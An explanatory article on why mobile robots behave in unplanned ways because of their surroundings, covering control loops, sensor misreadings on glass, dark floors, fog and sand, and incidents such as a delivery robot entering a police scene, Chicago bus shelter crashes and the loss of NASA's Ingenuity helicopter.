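# Unintended environment-driven behaviour in mobile robots: how it arises and how to anticipate it

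## How a mobile robot turns sensor readings into movement

A mobile robot is a machine that moves through its surroundings under its own control. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, delivery robots, planetary rovers, drones and driverless cars. All of them sometimes act in ways their designers never planned, often when every part is working. Prada reports in *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene* (2026) that on 15 June 2026 a DoorDash robot, a model called Dot, drove into a police operation in Chandler, Arizona, while delivering food. It stayed there while officers set off a flash-bang device and ordered it to turn around. A company technician eventually hauled it away in a truck.

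### The control loop

Every robot of this kind runs a control loop, a repeating cycle in which it senses, selects an action and moves. Each movement changes what it senses next. DoorDash lists Dot's sensors as eight outward-facing cameras, four radar units and three lidars, which measure distance with laser light. A camera outputs a grid of brightness values and a lidar outputs a set of distances, but none of the sensors outputs a fact such as "there is a kerb ahead".

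Software then turns these numbers into an estimate of the surroundings. According to The Spoon's *DoorDash Rolls Out Delivery Robot and an AI-Powered Delivery Orchestration Platform*, Dot's perception module works out where the robot is and builds a changing model of pedestrians, street furniture, kerbs, driveways and nearby movement. A planning layer picks a path through that model, and the motors turn the wheels. The sensors then take new readings from the robot's new position, and the cycle repeats.

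Between readings, the robot moves using old information. If it moves at speed v and each cycle takes time T, it travels a distance v × T before its estimate updates. Dot can reach 20 miles per hour, or about 8.9 metres per second, according to Arizona Technology Council's *DoorDash rolls out robots in Tempe and Mesa*. With an assumed cycle of a tenth of a second, it would travel 0.9 metres between updates at that speed and 0.22 metres at 5 miles per hour.

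The estimate can also be wrong from the start. Brooks (1986) observes in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* that all sensors have some error and that two sensors measuring the same thing will often disagree. Sometimes the reason is ordinary noise. At other times the sensor and its software are operating outside the conditions in which they work, and often nobody can state exactly what those conditions are. The robot still has to act when its readings are wrong or conflict with each other.

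### Reactive, planned and learned control

Designers differ most over the step between sensor reading and action. Reactive control links readings to motors almost directly, with little or no stored picture of the world. Brooks's obstacle-avoiding module is an example. It uses sonar, which measures distance from the echo of a sound, and treats each detected point as the source of a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance. The module adds these forces to one that pulls in the desired direction of travel, and sends a steering command only if the resulting force is large enough. Brooks added a second layer above this one that makes the robot wander, and a third that sends it toward distant places that look reachable. A higher layer can override a lower layer's signals, but the lower layer keeps running.

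Under planned control, a robot builds a map from its sensor readings, searches the map for a route to the goal and then follows the route step by step. This was the standard approach until the mid-1980s. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two ways it can fail. The world may change while the planner is still calculating, so that the finished plan no longer fits. A step may also have an unexpected result, so that the robot carries out the remaining steps in the wrong place. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome", after the person who has to chase the robot and press its emergency stop.

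A reactive robot does not depend on a plan that can become outdated, but it also has no memory of earlier readings. Gat gives the example of a smooth wall that reflects sound away from the robot as a mirror reflects light. The sonar stops detecting the wall and the robot may drive into it, although a record of the readings from a moment earlier would have shown that the wall was there. Jenkins points out in *Control Architectures*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, that designers of reactive rules also have to list the relevant situations in advance. These limits became clear when reactive robots were given more ambitious tasks. Herbert, a robot built on Brooks's layered principle, was meant to find and fetch drink cans in an office, and Gat knew of no record that it had ever completed the task without a flaw.

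Many later designs combine the two. In Gat's three-layer design, a fast controller handles the immediate readings, a sequencer keeps track of what has happened so far, and a slower deliberator makes predictions and plans. Gat says the controller should detect its own failures, since no one can build one that never fails. This requirement is sensible, but it covers only the task the controller was written for. A wall-following routine detects no failure if the wheels turn as commanded and the robot keeps its distance from every wall, even when the wall leads somewhere the robot should not go.

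In learned control, a training procedure, not a programmer, sets the link from reading to action. It adjusts the software, usually a neural network, until its outputs score well on examples or in repeated trials. According to Jenkins, most reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward, aims at reactive rules, so learning often changes how the rule is produced but not the loop the robot runs. The weak point is then the training data. Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021) warn in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* that a systematic gap in this data is likely to reappear as a gap in the robot's behaviour. For example, a network trained on data without police cordons has had no chance to learn what to do at one.

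Commercial robots mix these methods. DoorDash's engineers write that Dot's software combines deep learning with search-based algorithms. A single vehicle can therefore go wrong because of an outdated plan or a gap in its training.

### One program in two places

Whichever method designers choose, the robot's path depends on its surroundings as well as its program. Herbert Simon's classic illustration, in the chapter "The Psychology of Thinking" of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (first published in 1969), is an ant crossing a beach. The ant climbs a small dune at an angle, goes round a pebble, and reaches home by a jagged path that would be hard to describe geometrically. It knows roughly where home is but cannot foresee the obstacles, so it deals with each as it comes. Simon argues that the path's complexity comes from the beach. Another small creature with its home in the same spot might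 well follow a similar path, as might an ant-sized machine with a few simple rules for slopes and obstacles.

Simon offered this as a hypothesis to test, and he saw that it was difficult to extend to people, who carry a great deal of stored information. He dealt with this by counting memory as part of the environment to which the thinker adapts. A modern robot raises the same difficulty, since it may carry a detailed map and a large trained network. Simon's answer fits the robot fairly well, because an out-of-date map misdirects it much as a misleading street does. Simon also remarks that his ant is easy to trap into deep detours because it looks only a short way ahead.

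Brooks adopted the idea as the first of his design principles and added that the complexity may lie in an observer's description. This caution is useful when reading news about robots. Prada's headline describes the Arizona robot as refusing to leave, which implies that it made a decision, but a rule and an unusual street may be enough to explain its behaviour.

Gat fixes the distinction with a capital letter. A "Behavior" is a piece of code; a "behavior" is what happens when that code runs on a robot in an environment. In symbols, let x be the robot's position and E its surroundings. One turn of the loop is then:

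- reading = h(x, E)
- command = π(reading)
- next position = f(x, command, E)

The programmer, or the training procedure, supplies π. The surroundings enter the other two lines, and there the designer can only guess at them.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Take a simplified robot that drives down the middle of a passage and uses Brooks's inverse-square repulsion to keep clear of the nearest point of the wall on each side. If each wall lies d metres from the centre line and the robot has strayed x metres from it, the net push back towards the centre is

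F = 1/(d − x)² − 1/(d + x)²

If the robot moves sideways by 0.2 × F metres in each cycle, where F is the push, then a robot 10 centimetres off centre in a hall 6 metres wide receives a push of 0.015 and moves 3 millimetres back towards the centre. Over many cycles it settles on the centre line. The centre line is a stable equilibrium, which means that the control loop returns the robot to it after a small disturbance.

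In a corridor 1.2 metres wide, the same 10-centimetre error produces a push of 1.96. The robot moves 39 centimetres, which leaves it 29 centimetres off centre on the other side. The next push, 9.3, would move it 1.85 metres sideways, more than the width of the corridor, so it hits the wall. For small errors F is close to 4x/d³, and each cycle multiplies the error by 1 − 0.8/d³. The error shrinks only if d is greater than about 0.74 metres. The rule therefore steers well in any passage wider than about 1.5 metres and fails in any narrower one, even with the same code and an undamaged robot. A team that tested it only in the hall would have had good reason to approve it.

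### What counts as unintended behaviour

The crash in the corridor is an unintended behaviour, meaning a pattern of action that the designers neither specified nor wanted. The term applies whatever the cause, even if no part has failed. Investigators usually try to rule out three familiar causes first, all of which have familiar remedies. A delivery robot might, for example, keep drifting left towards the gutter.

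A broken part could cause the drift, such as a left-wheel sensor that has stopped counting turns. A programming error could cause the same drift, such as a minus sign where the steering formula needs a plus. So could an attacker nearby who transmits false satellite-positioning signals to shift the robot's estimate of its position. Replacing the sensor fixes the first problem, correcting the code fixes the second, and stopping the false signals fixes the third.

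The drift may instead arise because the pavement slopes towards the gutter more steeply than any on which the designers tuned the steering. This can happen even when all the parts meet their specification, the code does what its authors intended, and nobody is interfering with the robot. If the slope is the cause, the drift will disappear when the engineers take the robot to a flatter street and return when they bring it back.

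Carmakers use a similar division, set out in standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The ISO 26262 series covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, including random hardware failures and systematic mistakes. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022) covers hazards from what it calls functional insufficiencies, where the specification left something out or a component performs less well than the task requires. According to its introduction, a system that relies on sensing its surroundings can behave hazardously even without the faults that ISO 26262 addresses.

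The distinction between a slip and an incomplete specification is not always clear. If a robot has no rule for police tape, one engineer may call the omission a mistake, while another may say that nobody had asked for such a rule. Outsiders often cannot tell which one occurred. La Nación's *¡Salí de ahí! Un robot que hace delivery se metió* describes how the Arizona robot headed straight for the scene and then stood still, and KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026) confirms that it approached during the operation, but neither gives a technical cause for the approach. DoorDash maintains that the robot behaved as intended, but said it was still investigating.

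### Operating domain and non-mission interactions

One way to control behaviour that depends on the surroundings is to restrict where and when the robot runs. A robot's operating domain is the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is approved to run. The Arizona Technology Council reports that the early Arizona service of Dot, DoorDash's delivery robot, covered streets near a university campus in Tempe and two large areas of Mesa, and that Dot could use roads, bike lanes, sidewalks and driveways. Mugglehead's *DoorDash's Dot delivery robot brings toothpaste and tacos to Arizona customers* says that the city's pilot rules in Riverside, California, keep the robot within 13 miles of the centre and limit it to 5 miles per hour on sidewalks and 20 in bike lanes.

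Such limits control where a robot may go and how fast, but they do much less to control what it will meet there. A police cordon, for example, can appear on any permitted street. Harper and Caleb-Solly base a hazard analysis method on this point and illustrate it with a robot waiter in a café. Its designers will have planned for mission interactions, such as those with customers who order drinks and the tables where the robot sets them down. The robot may also encounter a hole in the floor, children who have no interest in ordering, a pet, or a guide dog beside its owner's chair. These encounters are non-mission interactions, which are not part of the robot's task but which it must still get through safely.

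The two researchers argue that ordinary design practice often overlooks such encounters, and that engineers usually compensate by having people supervise the machine or by constraining its environment until the number of possible interactions is manageable. DoorDash does both. It limits where Dot can travel and how fast, and remote operators can step in when the robot meets a problem. A local team handles whatever the operators cannot resolve remotely.

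One reason to constrain a robot's environment is that this reduces the number of situations the robot can encounter. If 20 features of a café can each be present or absent independently, they form 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million. Removing ten of the features leaves 1,024. This reduction is possible in a fenced warehouse but mostly not on a public pavement, where the operator cannot decide who or what turns up. Harper and Caleb-Solly call such surroundings unbounded and note that estimates of total risk become unreliable there because they assume a complete list of hazards.

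No complete list of unintended behaviours exists, but five mechanisms recur in very different machines, and each disturbs the control loop in its own way.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong in the control loop | What a bystander might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Misread surroundings | The readings fit a scene other than the real one | A robot brakes for a shadow |
| Attraction | The control rule itself steers the robot towards a stimulus | A robot keeps returning to a lamp |
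| Stopping when nothing blocks the way | The planner finds no movement that it rates as safe or as an improvement | A robot stands in front of a gap it could pass |
| Immobilisation | The motors run, but ground, water or an obstacle prevents movement | Wheels spin and dig into sand |
| Conflict between built-in rules | Rules that work well separately call for incompatible actions | A vehicle circles the same street for hours |

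## Surfaces, light and weather that mislead sensors

A robot's software has to make assumptions to estimate the robot's surroundings from sensor readings, for example that floors reflect light. When an assumption is false, the robot can misread the scene even if every sensor works to specification.

| Sensor | What it measures | What the software infers | Where the inference fails |
|---|---|---|---|
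| Infrared cliff sensor | Strength of the light returning from the floor | Whether there is floor below | Black carpet |
| Camera | Brightness at each pixel | Edges, objects, distances | Glare, darkness, fog, clean glass |
| Satellite receiver | Travel time of radio signals | Position on the Earth | Streets between tall buildings |
| Motion-tracking camera | Shift of ground features between images | Speed over the ground | Smooth sand |
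| Lidar | Travel time of a laser pulse | Distance to a surface | Glass, mirrors, fog |

### Black carpet

Robot vacuum cleaners have cliff sensors under their front edge to keep them from falling down stairs. In the simplest kind, an infrared lamp shines at the floor and a detector measures how much light comes back. If little light returns, the software treats this as a drop and the robot backs away.

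The strength of the returning light, S, depends on the floor's reflectance ρ (the fraction of light it sends back) and on its distance h from the sensor. Roughly,

S = kρ/h²

where k is a constant for the sensor. One reading cannot settle two unknowns, so the designer assumes that floors are reasonably pale. Take a pale floor that reflects 60% of the infrared light and a black carpet that reflects 3%, both 3 centimetres below the sensor. The carpet returns a twentieth of the light. A pale floor would return the same amount from 3 × √20, or about 13 centimetres, which is not far short of the height of a stair. A threshold that reliably stops the robot at stairs may therefore stop it at the carpet too, and a rug with a black border can confine it to the middle. An owner who covers the sensors with tape gets the carpet cleaned but loses the protection on the stairs.

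Some sensors instead measure the angle at which the light returns, which varies with distance and hardly at all with colour. They still need enough light to measure the angle, so a very dark surface can make them fail too.

### Glare, darkness and fog

Camera software finds edges and objects by assuming that different surfaces produce different brightness values. Glare breaks this assumption because each pixel has a maximum value, 255 in a common 8-bit image, and anything brighter is recorded as that maximum. When the sun is low, a white van and the sky behind it may both reach the limit, and the edge between them disappears. A strong lamp at close range, such as the flashing light on an emergency vehicle, can also push part of the image to the limit.

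In darkness, camera images are noisy because each pixel collects few photons. A pixel that collects N photons has a random error of about √N, so 10,000 photons give an error of 1% and 100 photons give an error of 10%, enough to hide a dark coat against a dark hedge. A longer exposure collects more light, but a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 20 centimetres during an exposure of a tenth of a second, which blurs the image.

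Fog scatters light out of the line of sight and adds a grey veil of its own. The contrast of an object x metres away falls from its clear-air value C₀ to

C = C₀e^(−βx)

where β measures how dense the fog is. By a common definition, visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which makes β about 3 divided by the visibility. If the visibility is 50 metres, a pedestrian 20 metres away keeps 30% of the normal contrast. A lidar's light has to cross the fog twice, so the echo from the same pedestrian has only about 9% of its clear-air strength, assuming that the fog scatters laser light about as much as visible light. Droplets near the sensor also return some light, and the software may record them as an obstacle. Radar passes through fog with little loss because its wavelength, a few millimetres in the units on cars, is far larger than a droplet. The picture it gives is much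 coarser.

### Satellite positioning between tall buildings

A satellite receiver times radio signals from at least four satellites and multiplies each travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Three distances would be enough to find its position, and the fourth lets it correct its own clock. The calculation assumes every signal travelled in a straight line, but between tall buildings the receiver may pick up only a reflection of a signal.

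Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a street 20 metres wide, with buildings 20 metres high on both sides, and a satellite lies directly across the street at 45 degrees above the horizon. The building on the satellite's side blocks the direct signal, which would reach it at a height of only 10 metres. Some of the signal clears the roof, however, and reflects off the opposite façade to reach the robot from behind. This detour adds 2 × 10 × cos 45°, or about 14 metres. The receiver treats the satellite as that much farther away than it is, which shifts its position estimate. The size of the shift depends on the other satellites, but even a third of those 14 metres could make a robot on the pavement appear in the traffic lane on its map. If the software then steers to correct this apparent error, the robot leaves its path.

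A robot can instead find its position by comparing camera images with a stored record of what each place looks like. Popular Science reports that Coco Robotics, a delivery-robot company, announced in March 2026 that it would adopt such a system from the mapping firm Niantic Spatial for areas with poor satellite reception. This avoids errors caused by radio reflections but makes positioning subject to the camera's weaknesses.

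### The last flight of Ingenuity

Mars has no positioning satellites, so NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, the first aircraft to fly on another world, measured its movement with a camera that pointed at the ground. The principle is simple. If the camera is h metres up and features directly below appear to shift at ω radians per second, after the software subtracts the aircraft's own rotation, the speed over the ground is

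v = hω

At a height of 12 metres, an image shift of 0.1 radians per second means a speed of 1.2 metres per second. The calculation works only if the height is correct and the software can follow features from one image to the next. According to NASA, Ingenuity's algorithm predicted where features from recent images should appear, found where they did appear, and used the difference to correct its estimates of position, velocity and attitude (tilt and heading).

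Engineers designed the Ingenuity Mars helicopter for up to five flights over flat, pebbly ground. It made 72, and the last few took it over sand ripples in Jezero Crater. *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes that flight's route as the widest stretch of relatively featureless sand the helicopter had ever crossed. According to SpaceNews, the helicopter's engineers later said that navigation problems began on Flight 70 and triggered an emergency landing on Flight 71. Ingenuity touched down while moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed its designers had allowed for, apparently without damage.

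Ingenuity's Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to check the aircraft and photograph the area. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered, took pictures and began to descend after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting. In the most likely scenario, it hit the slope of a ripple at high sideways speed and tipped abruptly, which overloaded the rotor blades. All four snapped about a third of the way from the tip.

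Without camera corrections, a navigation system of this kind has to estimate speed by adding up its accelerometer readings, so small errors grow over time. If its estimate of tilt is wrong by an assumed 1 degree, it counts part of Martian gravity (3.7 metres per second squared) as a sideways acceleration of 0.065 metres per second squared. After 12 seconds the speed estimate is wrong by 0.8 metres per second, which is more than the design limit of about 0.5 for sideways speed at landing.

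JPL treats its explanation as the best fit to limited data. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said that several scenarios were viable and that a lack of surface texture was the most likely. At a briefing covered by SpaceNews, he also said that steep slopes may have contributed, and that fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 may have broken the blades just before the landing. These possibilities concern how the helicopter broke more than why it came down fast. The evidence for the navigation failure is stronger, since two flights in a row over the same kind of sandy ground appear to have ended with a fast sideways landing.

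### Glass, mirrors and false maps

A lidar times the echo of a laser pulse and calculates

distance = c × t/2

where t is the time to the echo and c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. The formula assumes that the pulse went straight to the nearest surface and came straight back. It works on a painted wall because the rough paint scatters light in all directions, including back to the sensor. Clean glass lets most of the pulse through and reflects much of the rest away at an angle. As Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GlassGuard*, explain, the result may be a missing surface or a false point in a place where nothing exists.

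Suppose a robot stands 2 metres from a mirror, and a chair stands 1 metre in front of the mirror, slightly to one side so that it doesn't block the beam. The pulse travels 2 metres to the mirror and about 1 metre back to the chair, then returns the same way. It covers 6 metres in 20 nanoseconds, so the formula gives a distance of 3 metres. The software cannot detect that the path bent, so it places the chair 3 metres away in the direction the pulse left, at a false point 1 metre behind the mirror.

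If the robot is a metres from the mirror, the object is b metres from the mirror, and the two are s metres apart sideways, the false distance is √((a + b)² + s²). With a sideways gap of 0.3 metres, the false distance is 3.01 metres, so the small offset needed to clear the chair hardly matters.

The software then adds the reading to the robot's map, which is often a grid of cells. For an echo from 3 metres, it marks the cells along the beam as empty and the cell at the end as occupied. It therefore marks the mirror and the metre behind it as empty, and puts a nonexistent chair in the next room. More readings do not necessarily correct this. The reflection of a stationary chair stays in the same place as the robot moves, so each new echo reinforces the error.

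This error in the map can send the robot into the mirror. If its goal is in the next room and the real door is 6 metres along the wall, the planner may choose the false opening at the mirror because the route is shorter. A rule that stops the robot half a metre from any mapped obstacle will not prevent the crash, since the map shows a clear metre beyond the glass. The robot may also brake or swerve to avoid its own reflection. From 2 metres away, the reflection appears as an object 4 metres ahead. If the robot advances at 0.5 metres per second, the gap closes at 1 metre per second, as it would with another robot approaching at the same speed.

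In *Ghost-FWL*, Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) call such false points ghosts and show that they cause false object detections, faulty maps and faulty position estimates. They also note that more sensitive lidars, which have a longer range, amplify the weak echoes that cause ghosts. Their remedy is to record the full waveform, meaning the strength of the returning light over time, and train software to sort its peaks into objects, glass, ghosts and noise.

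The team labelled 24,412 frames from ten indoor and outdoor scenes. Removing the ghosts that the software found cut the error in a robot's estimated path by up to 66% and false detections due to ghosts by a factor of up to 50. Most robots cannot use the method yet, because commercial lidars typically output only finished points, not the waveforms the method needs. Ikeda and colleagues had to tap the sensor's internal electronics to get them.

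### Two bus shelters in Chicago

On 22 March 2026 a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove through the glass side panel of a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town neighbourhood. Two days later a Coco robot broke the glass of another shelter, in Old Town. Two city departments confirmed that both robots had struck the glass, in a joint statement quoted in Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*.

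Both companies have since given a cause. Serve said that all three of its sensor systems missed the glass at the same time, according to the Chicago Sun-Times article *Delivery robot apologizes in new bus shelter ad after shattering glass* (2026). Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, repeated this in *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), a news article on the website of GRASP Lab, the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory. He added that the glass was hard to see in the robot's video.

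Carl Hansen, a vice president of Coco, said in the same article that dull weather had made the glass hard to detect through the robot's sensors, and that a remote operator had then decided to steer around one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter. He said the crash "was not a sensor malfunction". Reports differ on whether the crash happened in the morning or at about 4 p.m., the time given in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1568* (2026), but GRASP Lab's article describes cloudy conditions at both crashes.

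The two crashes looked much alike on the news, but in Coco's case a person made the decision that sent the robot into the glass. The Chicago Sun-Times reports that a person always monitors Coco's robots, while Serve's largely drive themselves. Human supervision does not always make up for weak sensors, because a remote operator has to rely on the robot's own sensors, and poor light can mislead both the person and the software.

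Serve's account that the robot failed to detect the glass explains why it did not stop, but not why it turned. In the videos that Popular Science describes, the robot had driven almost halfway past the shelter when it suddenly turned towards it. CBS News later filmed another company's robot driving along the same stretch without trouble. This shows that the route was passable, but it is little evidence of how well that robot's sensors would have worked in the light on the day of the crash.

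### What combining sensors repairs

Designers fit several kinds of sensor because each has different weaknesses. A lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, where a camera performs poorly. Radar can detect a car through fog that weakens both lidar and cameras. If the satellite position suddenly jumps 14 metres, sensors that count wheel turns can show that the jump is false. Kashani calls Serve's version a "Swiss cheese" approach, in which the other sensors usually detect what one misses.

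The benefit depends on whether the sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three sensors misses one pane of glass in a hundred. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same pane once in a million times (0.01³). Now suppose that one pane in a thousand is so clean and dimly lit that each sensor has an even chance of missing it, and that each sensor misses 0.95% of the other panes. The chance that all three miss the same pane is then

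0.001 × 0.5³ + 0.999 × 0.0095³ ≈ 0.000126

or about once in 8,000 panes. Each sensor still misses about 1% of panes overall, so a company that tested them one at a time would not notice the difference.

Clean glass is a plausible cause of such shared errors. Ashish Deelip Ghatge, a robotics engineer who works for neither company, told The Food Institute's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Chicago Bus Shelters* that lidar light passes through glass or bounces off it, and that stereo cameras need surface texture. Vijay Kumar, the University of Pennsylvania's dean of engineering, suggests in the GRASP Lab article that dirt and snow make shelter glass easier to detect in winter, and that a rainstorm can make it transparent again. He was guessing about Chicago, but glass washed clean by rain would affect every optical sensor on a robot on the same day, including both lidar and stereo cameras.

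Ultrasonic sensing can partly solve this problem because sound does not pass through glass as light does. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali and colleagues, 2025) describes a 280-gram drone with an ultrasonic sensor and an infrared depth camera. The camera registers most of a pane as empty space, but where the glass faces it squarely, the pane returns a small bright spot at the correct distance. The software looks for this spot and fills the empty area around it with a solid surface. The ultrasonic reading helps it discard objects behind the pane.

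Hopkins and colleagues carried the drone by hand towards a single pane. With nothing behind the glass, the system detected it 96% of the time head-on and 83.3% of the time at an angle of 5 degrees. With objects behind it, ultrasound raised the head-on rate from 65.7% to 79.6%, but the rate at 5 degrees was 41.3% with or without ultrasound. They attribute this lack of improvement to the fixed ultrasonic sensor, which measures in only one direction. A tilted pane can reflect sound as well as light away from the robot, as in Gat's example of the smooth wall that sonar failed to detect.

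Guo and colleagues kept the camera and lidar but changed how the software combines them in their system, GlassGuard. A vision model marks the glass in the camera image, and the software estimates the pane's position from lidar points on the surrounding frame. It then checks the pane's angle against the image and removes the pane from the map if later views contradict it. They drove a wheeled robot for 2.1 kilometres through nine scenes, by day and night, past glass doors, office partitions, balustrades and tinted windows. They compared the results with glass they had marked by hand and with two earlier methods, the camera-only MonoGlass3D and GlassRecon, which combines a camera with distance measurements.

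| Method | Glass found at least once | Glass within 2 m on the current map | False obstacle cells per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlassGuard, panoramic camera | 85.2% | 89.1% | 15.3 |
| GlassGuard, ordinary camera | 82.1% | 84.4% | 16.7 |
| GlassRecon | 44.4% | 83.1% | 85.4 |
| MonoGlass3D | 61.0% | 98.1% | 290.2 |

MonoGlass3D covers the most nearby glass but fills the map with so many false obstacles that planned routes become shorter or disappear in some scenes. The figures for glass coverage and planned routes mean little without each other, because a robot that detects all glass but does not move is of little use. The scoring is also generous, because the cells are 1 metre wide and the figures for nearby glass accept an obstacle in a neighbouring cell. With half-metre cells, the panoramic version's score falls from 89.1% to 81.3%.

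GlassGuard takes about 0.74 seconds to process each frame on a laptop, during which a robot moving at 5 miles per hour travels 1.7 metres. In some example scenes, the planned route ran straight through real glass when GlassGuard was off. The team did not measure its effect on how often robots crash.

After its crash, Serve also changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. If the robot gets the shelter's location from a stored map, this precaution works even when no sensor detects the glass. It does not help at a shelter missing from the map, or at a glass shopfront that nobody has listed as a hazard. It also depends on the robot locating itself accurately, and satellite positioning may be wrong by several metres in a street of tall buildings.

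## Attraction to lights, signals and other stimuli

A robot is attracted to a stimulus when its control rule steers it towards whatever causes the sensor reading. This is different from failing to avoid the stimulus. Engineers often want attraction, for example so that a robot vacuum cleaner can find its charging dock. But if something else gives the same reading as the dock, the robot can end up in the wrong place even though it measured the stimulus correctly.

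### Grey Walter's tortoises

William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two light-seeking robots, Elmer and Elsie, with his wife Vivian in the late 1940s. People called them tortoises because of their shells. *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) reconstructs how they worked from Walter's unpublished notes, old photographs and a circuit diagram. Elmer probably dates from the second half of 1948, because Walter's son remembered no talk of robots that spring and a newspaper reported in December 1949 that Elmer was more than a year old.

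Each tortoise had one photocell, two vacuum tubes that amplified its signal, two relays and two motors. The photocell sat on the steering column and always faced the same way as the single front wheel, which steered and drove the robot. The steering motor turned the column in one direction only, so the photocell swept round in full circles. The relays switched current between the motors according to the light (Walter, 1953, *The Design of M. Speculatrix*).

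| Light on the photocell | Steering motor | Driving motor | Headlamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Full speed | Half speed | On |
| Moderate | Off | Full speed | Off |
| Bright | Half speed | Full speed | On |

In the dark, a tortoise explored the room in loops. When the photocell swept past a moderate light, the steering motor stopped and the tortoise drove off at full speed. The wheel stayed at whatever angle it had at that moment, usually a little off straight ahead, so the tortoise slowly curved away until the photocell lost the light. The sweep then started again, and according to Walter's notes, each time it stopped, the light was closer to straight ahead.

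Close to a lamp, the light became strong enough to restart the steering motor, and the tortoise veered away. Brightness falls with the square of the distance, so the circuit's two light thresholds correspond to two distances. If a tortoise responded to a lamp from 3 metres, and veering required nine times as much light, it would turn away at 1 metre. It would then lose the lamp, find it again and return. Walter intended this behaviour and described it as a search for an optimum amount of light instead of a maximum.

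The circuit makes the veering plausible, but Holland is less sure that the photographs show it. One shows Elsie circling a lamp at a distance, but a tortoise that kept losing its aim would leave much the same track. In two others, Elsie may have been bumping into the candle's support.

Walter also planned for the tortoises to recharge themselves in a hutch fitted with a charger and a 20-watt lamp. With a fresh battery, a tortoise would be repelled by the lamp. As the battery ran down, the amplifier would weaken and the tortoise would need more light to turn away. If the amplification fell to a quarter, it would need four times as much light and would get twice as close to the lamp before turning. Once the battery was weak enough, it would drive into the hutch. Photographs show Elsie entering the hutch, but Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever worked. Walter expected that most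 tortoises left alone would run out of power on the way. The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch never got a charger.

### The mirror

Walter had not planned what happened at a mirror. He had added the headlamp only as an indicator, to show when the steering motor was running. In front of a mirror, the photocell picked up the headlamp's reflection, which switched the headlamp off. The reflection disappeared, so the headlamp came back on. If L is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, then

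next L = 1 − L

and neither value can last. According to Walter, the tortoise flickered and jigged in front of the glass. Two tortoises facing each other had a similar effect, since each switched off the light that was attracting the other.

*Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, a page on a robot history website, reproduces a talk from the 1950s in which Walter calls these effects "quite frankly, surprising to us" and adds that he should have predicted them. He knew his robot's parts and circuit, but his diagram did not include the connection that the mirror made between the lamp and the photocell.

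He also suggested that an observer might take the dance for self-recognition. The evidence for the dance is weaker than its fame suggests. In the best-known photograph, Elsie carries a candle so that a long exposure will record her path. Holland points out that the candle is much brighter than the headlamp and, unlike the headlamp, does not go out when the photocell detects it. The track looks more like repeated approaches to the candle's reflection, each ending in a bump against the mirror. According to the website page, a visitor to the Bristol laboratory that keeps two working replicas heard that the team there could not reproduce the dance satisfactorily. The circuit would make the headlamp flicker, but how the flicker affects the tortoise's movement is uncertain.

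### Steering with two sensors

The tortoise found a lamp by sweeping one sensor around. A robot can also compare two fixed sensors, as in the imaginary vehicles that the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg described in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. In one design, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side:

- left wheel speed = k × right reading
- right wheel speed = k × left reading

Suppose k is 0.1 metres per second per unit of light, the wheels are 0.2 metres apart, and the left and right sensors read 4 and 6. The left wheel runs at 0.6 metres per second and the right wheel at 0.4. The vehicle therefore turns right, towards the brighter side, at

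(0.6 − 0.4)/0.2 = 1 radian per second

or about 57 degrees per second. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the speeds swap and the vehicle turns left at the same rate, away from the light. The two vehicles have the same parts and differ only in where two wires go.

The turn continues until the readings match. Let φ be the angle between the vehicle's heading and the direction of the lamp. For a small vehicle, the difference between the readings is proportional to sin φ, so with crossed wires the vehicle turns towards the lamp at a rate of

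K sin φ, where K = kδg/d

Here δ is the distance between the sensors, d is the distance between the wheels, and g is how much the reading rises per metre towards the lamp. Rañó derives a general version of this formula in *A Model and Formal Analysis of Braitenberg Vehicles 2 and 3* (2012). The vehicle stops turning when it faces the lamp or directly away from it, but only the heading towards the lamp is stable. If K is 1 radian per second, a vehicle that starts 30 degrees off target and is held in one spot but free to turn will be within about 1.5 degrees of facing the lamp after three seconds. If the wires are uncrossed, the stable heading is directly away from the lamp.

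### Hitting, missing and settling

A moving vehicle may not reach the lamp even if its heading is stable. As it drives forward, the angle φ between its heading and a lamp to one side increases at a rate of v sin φ/r, where v is the vehicle's speed and r is its distance from the lamp. The vehicle has to turn towards the lamp faster than this to close in on it.

If the light follows the inverse-square law and the sensors sit directly above the axle, the total rate at which φ changes is

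(v/r) × sin φ × (1 − 2δ/d)

The angle shrinks only if the sensors are more than half as far apart as the wheels. With wheels 20 centimetres apart, this gives very different paths:

- With sensors 20 centimetres apart, the vehicle follows part of a circle straight into the lamp.
- With sensors 10 centimetres apart, the angle stays constant and the vehicle spirals in.
- With sensors 5 centimetres apart, a vehicle that starts 2 metres away and 30 degrees off target passes the lamp at a distance of half a metre and leaves. Its path is a parabola, like that of some comets around the sun.

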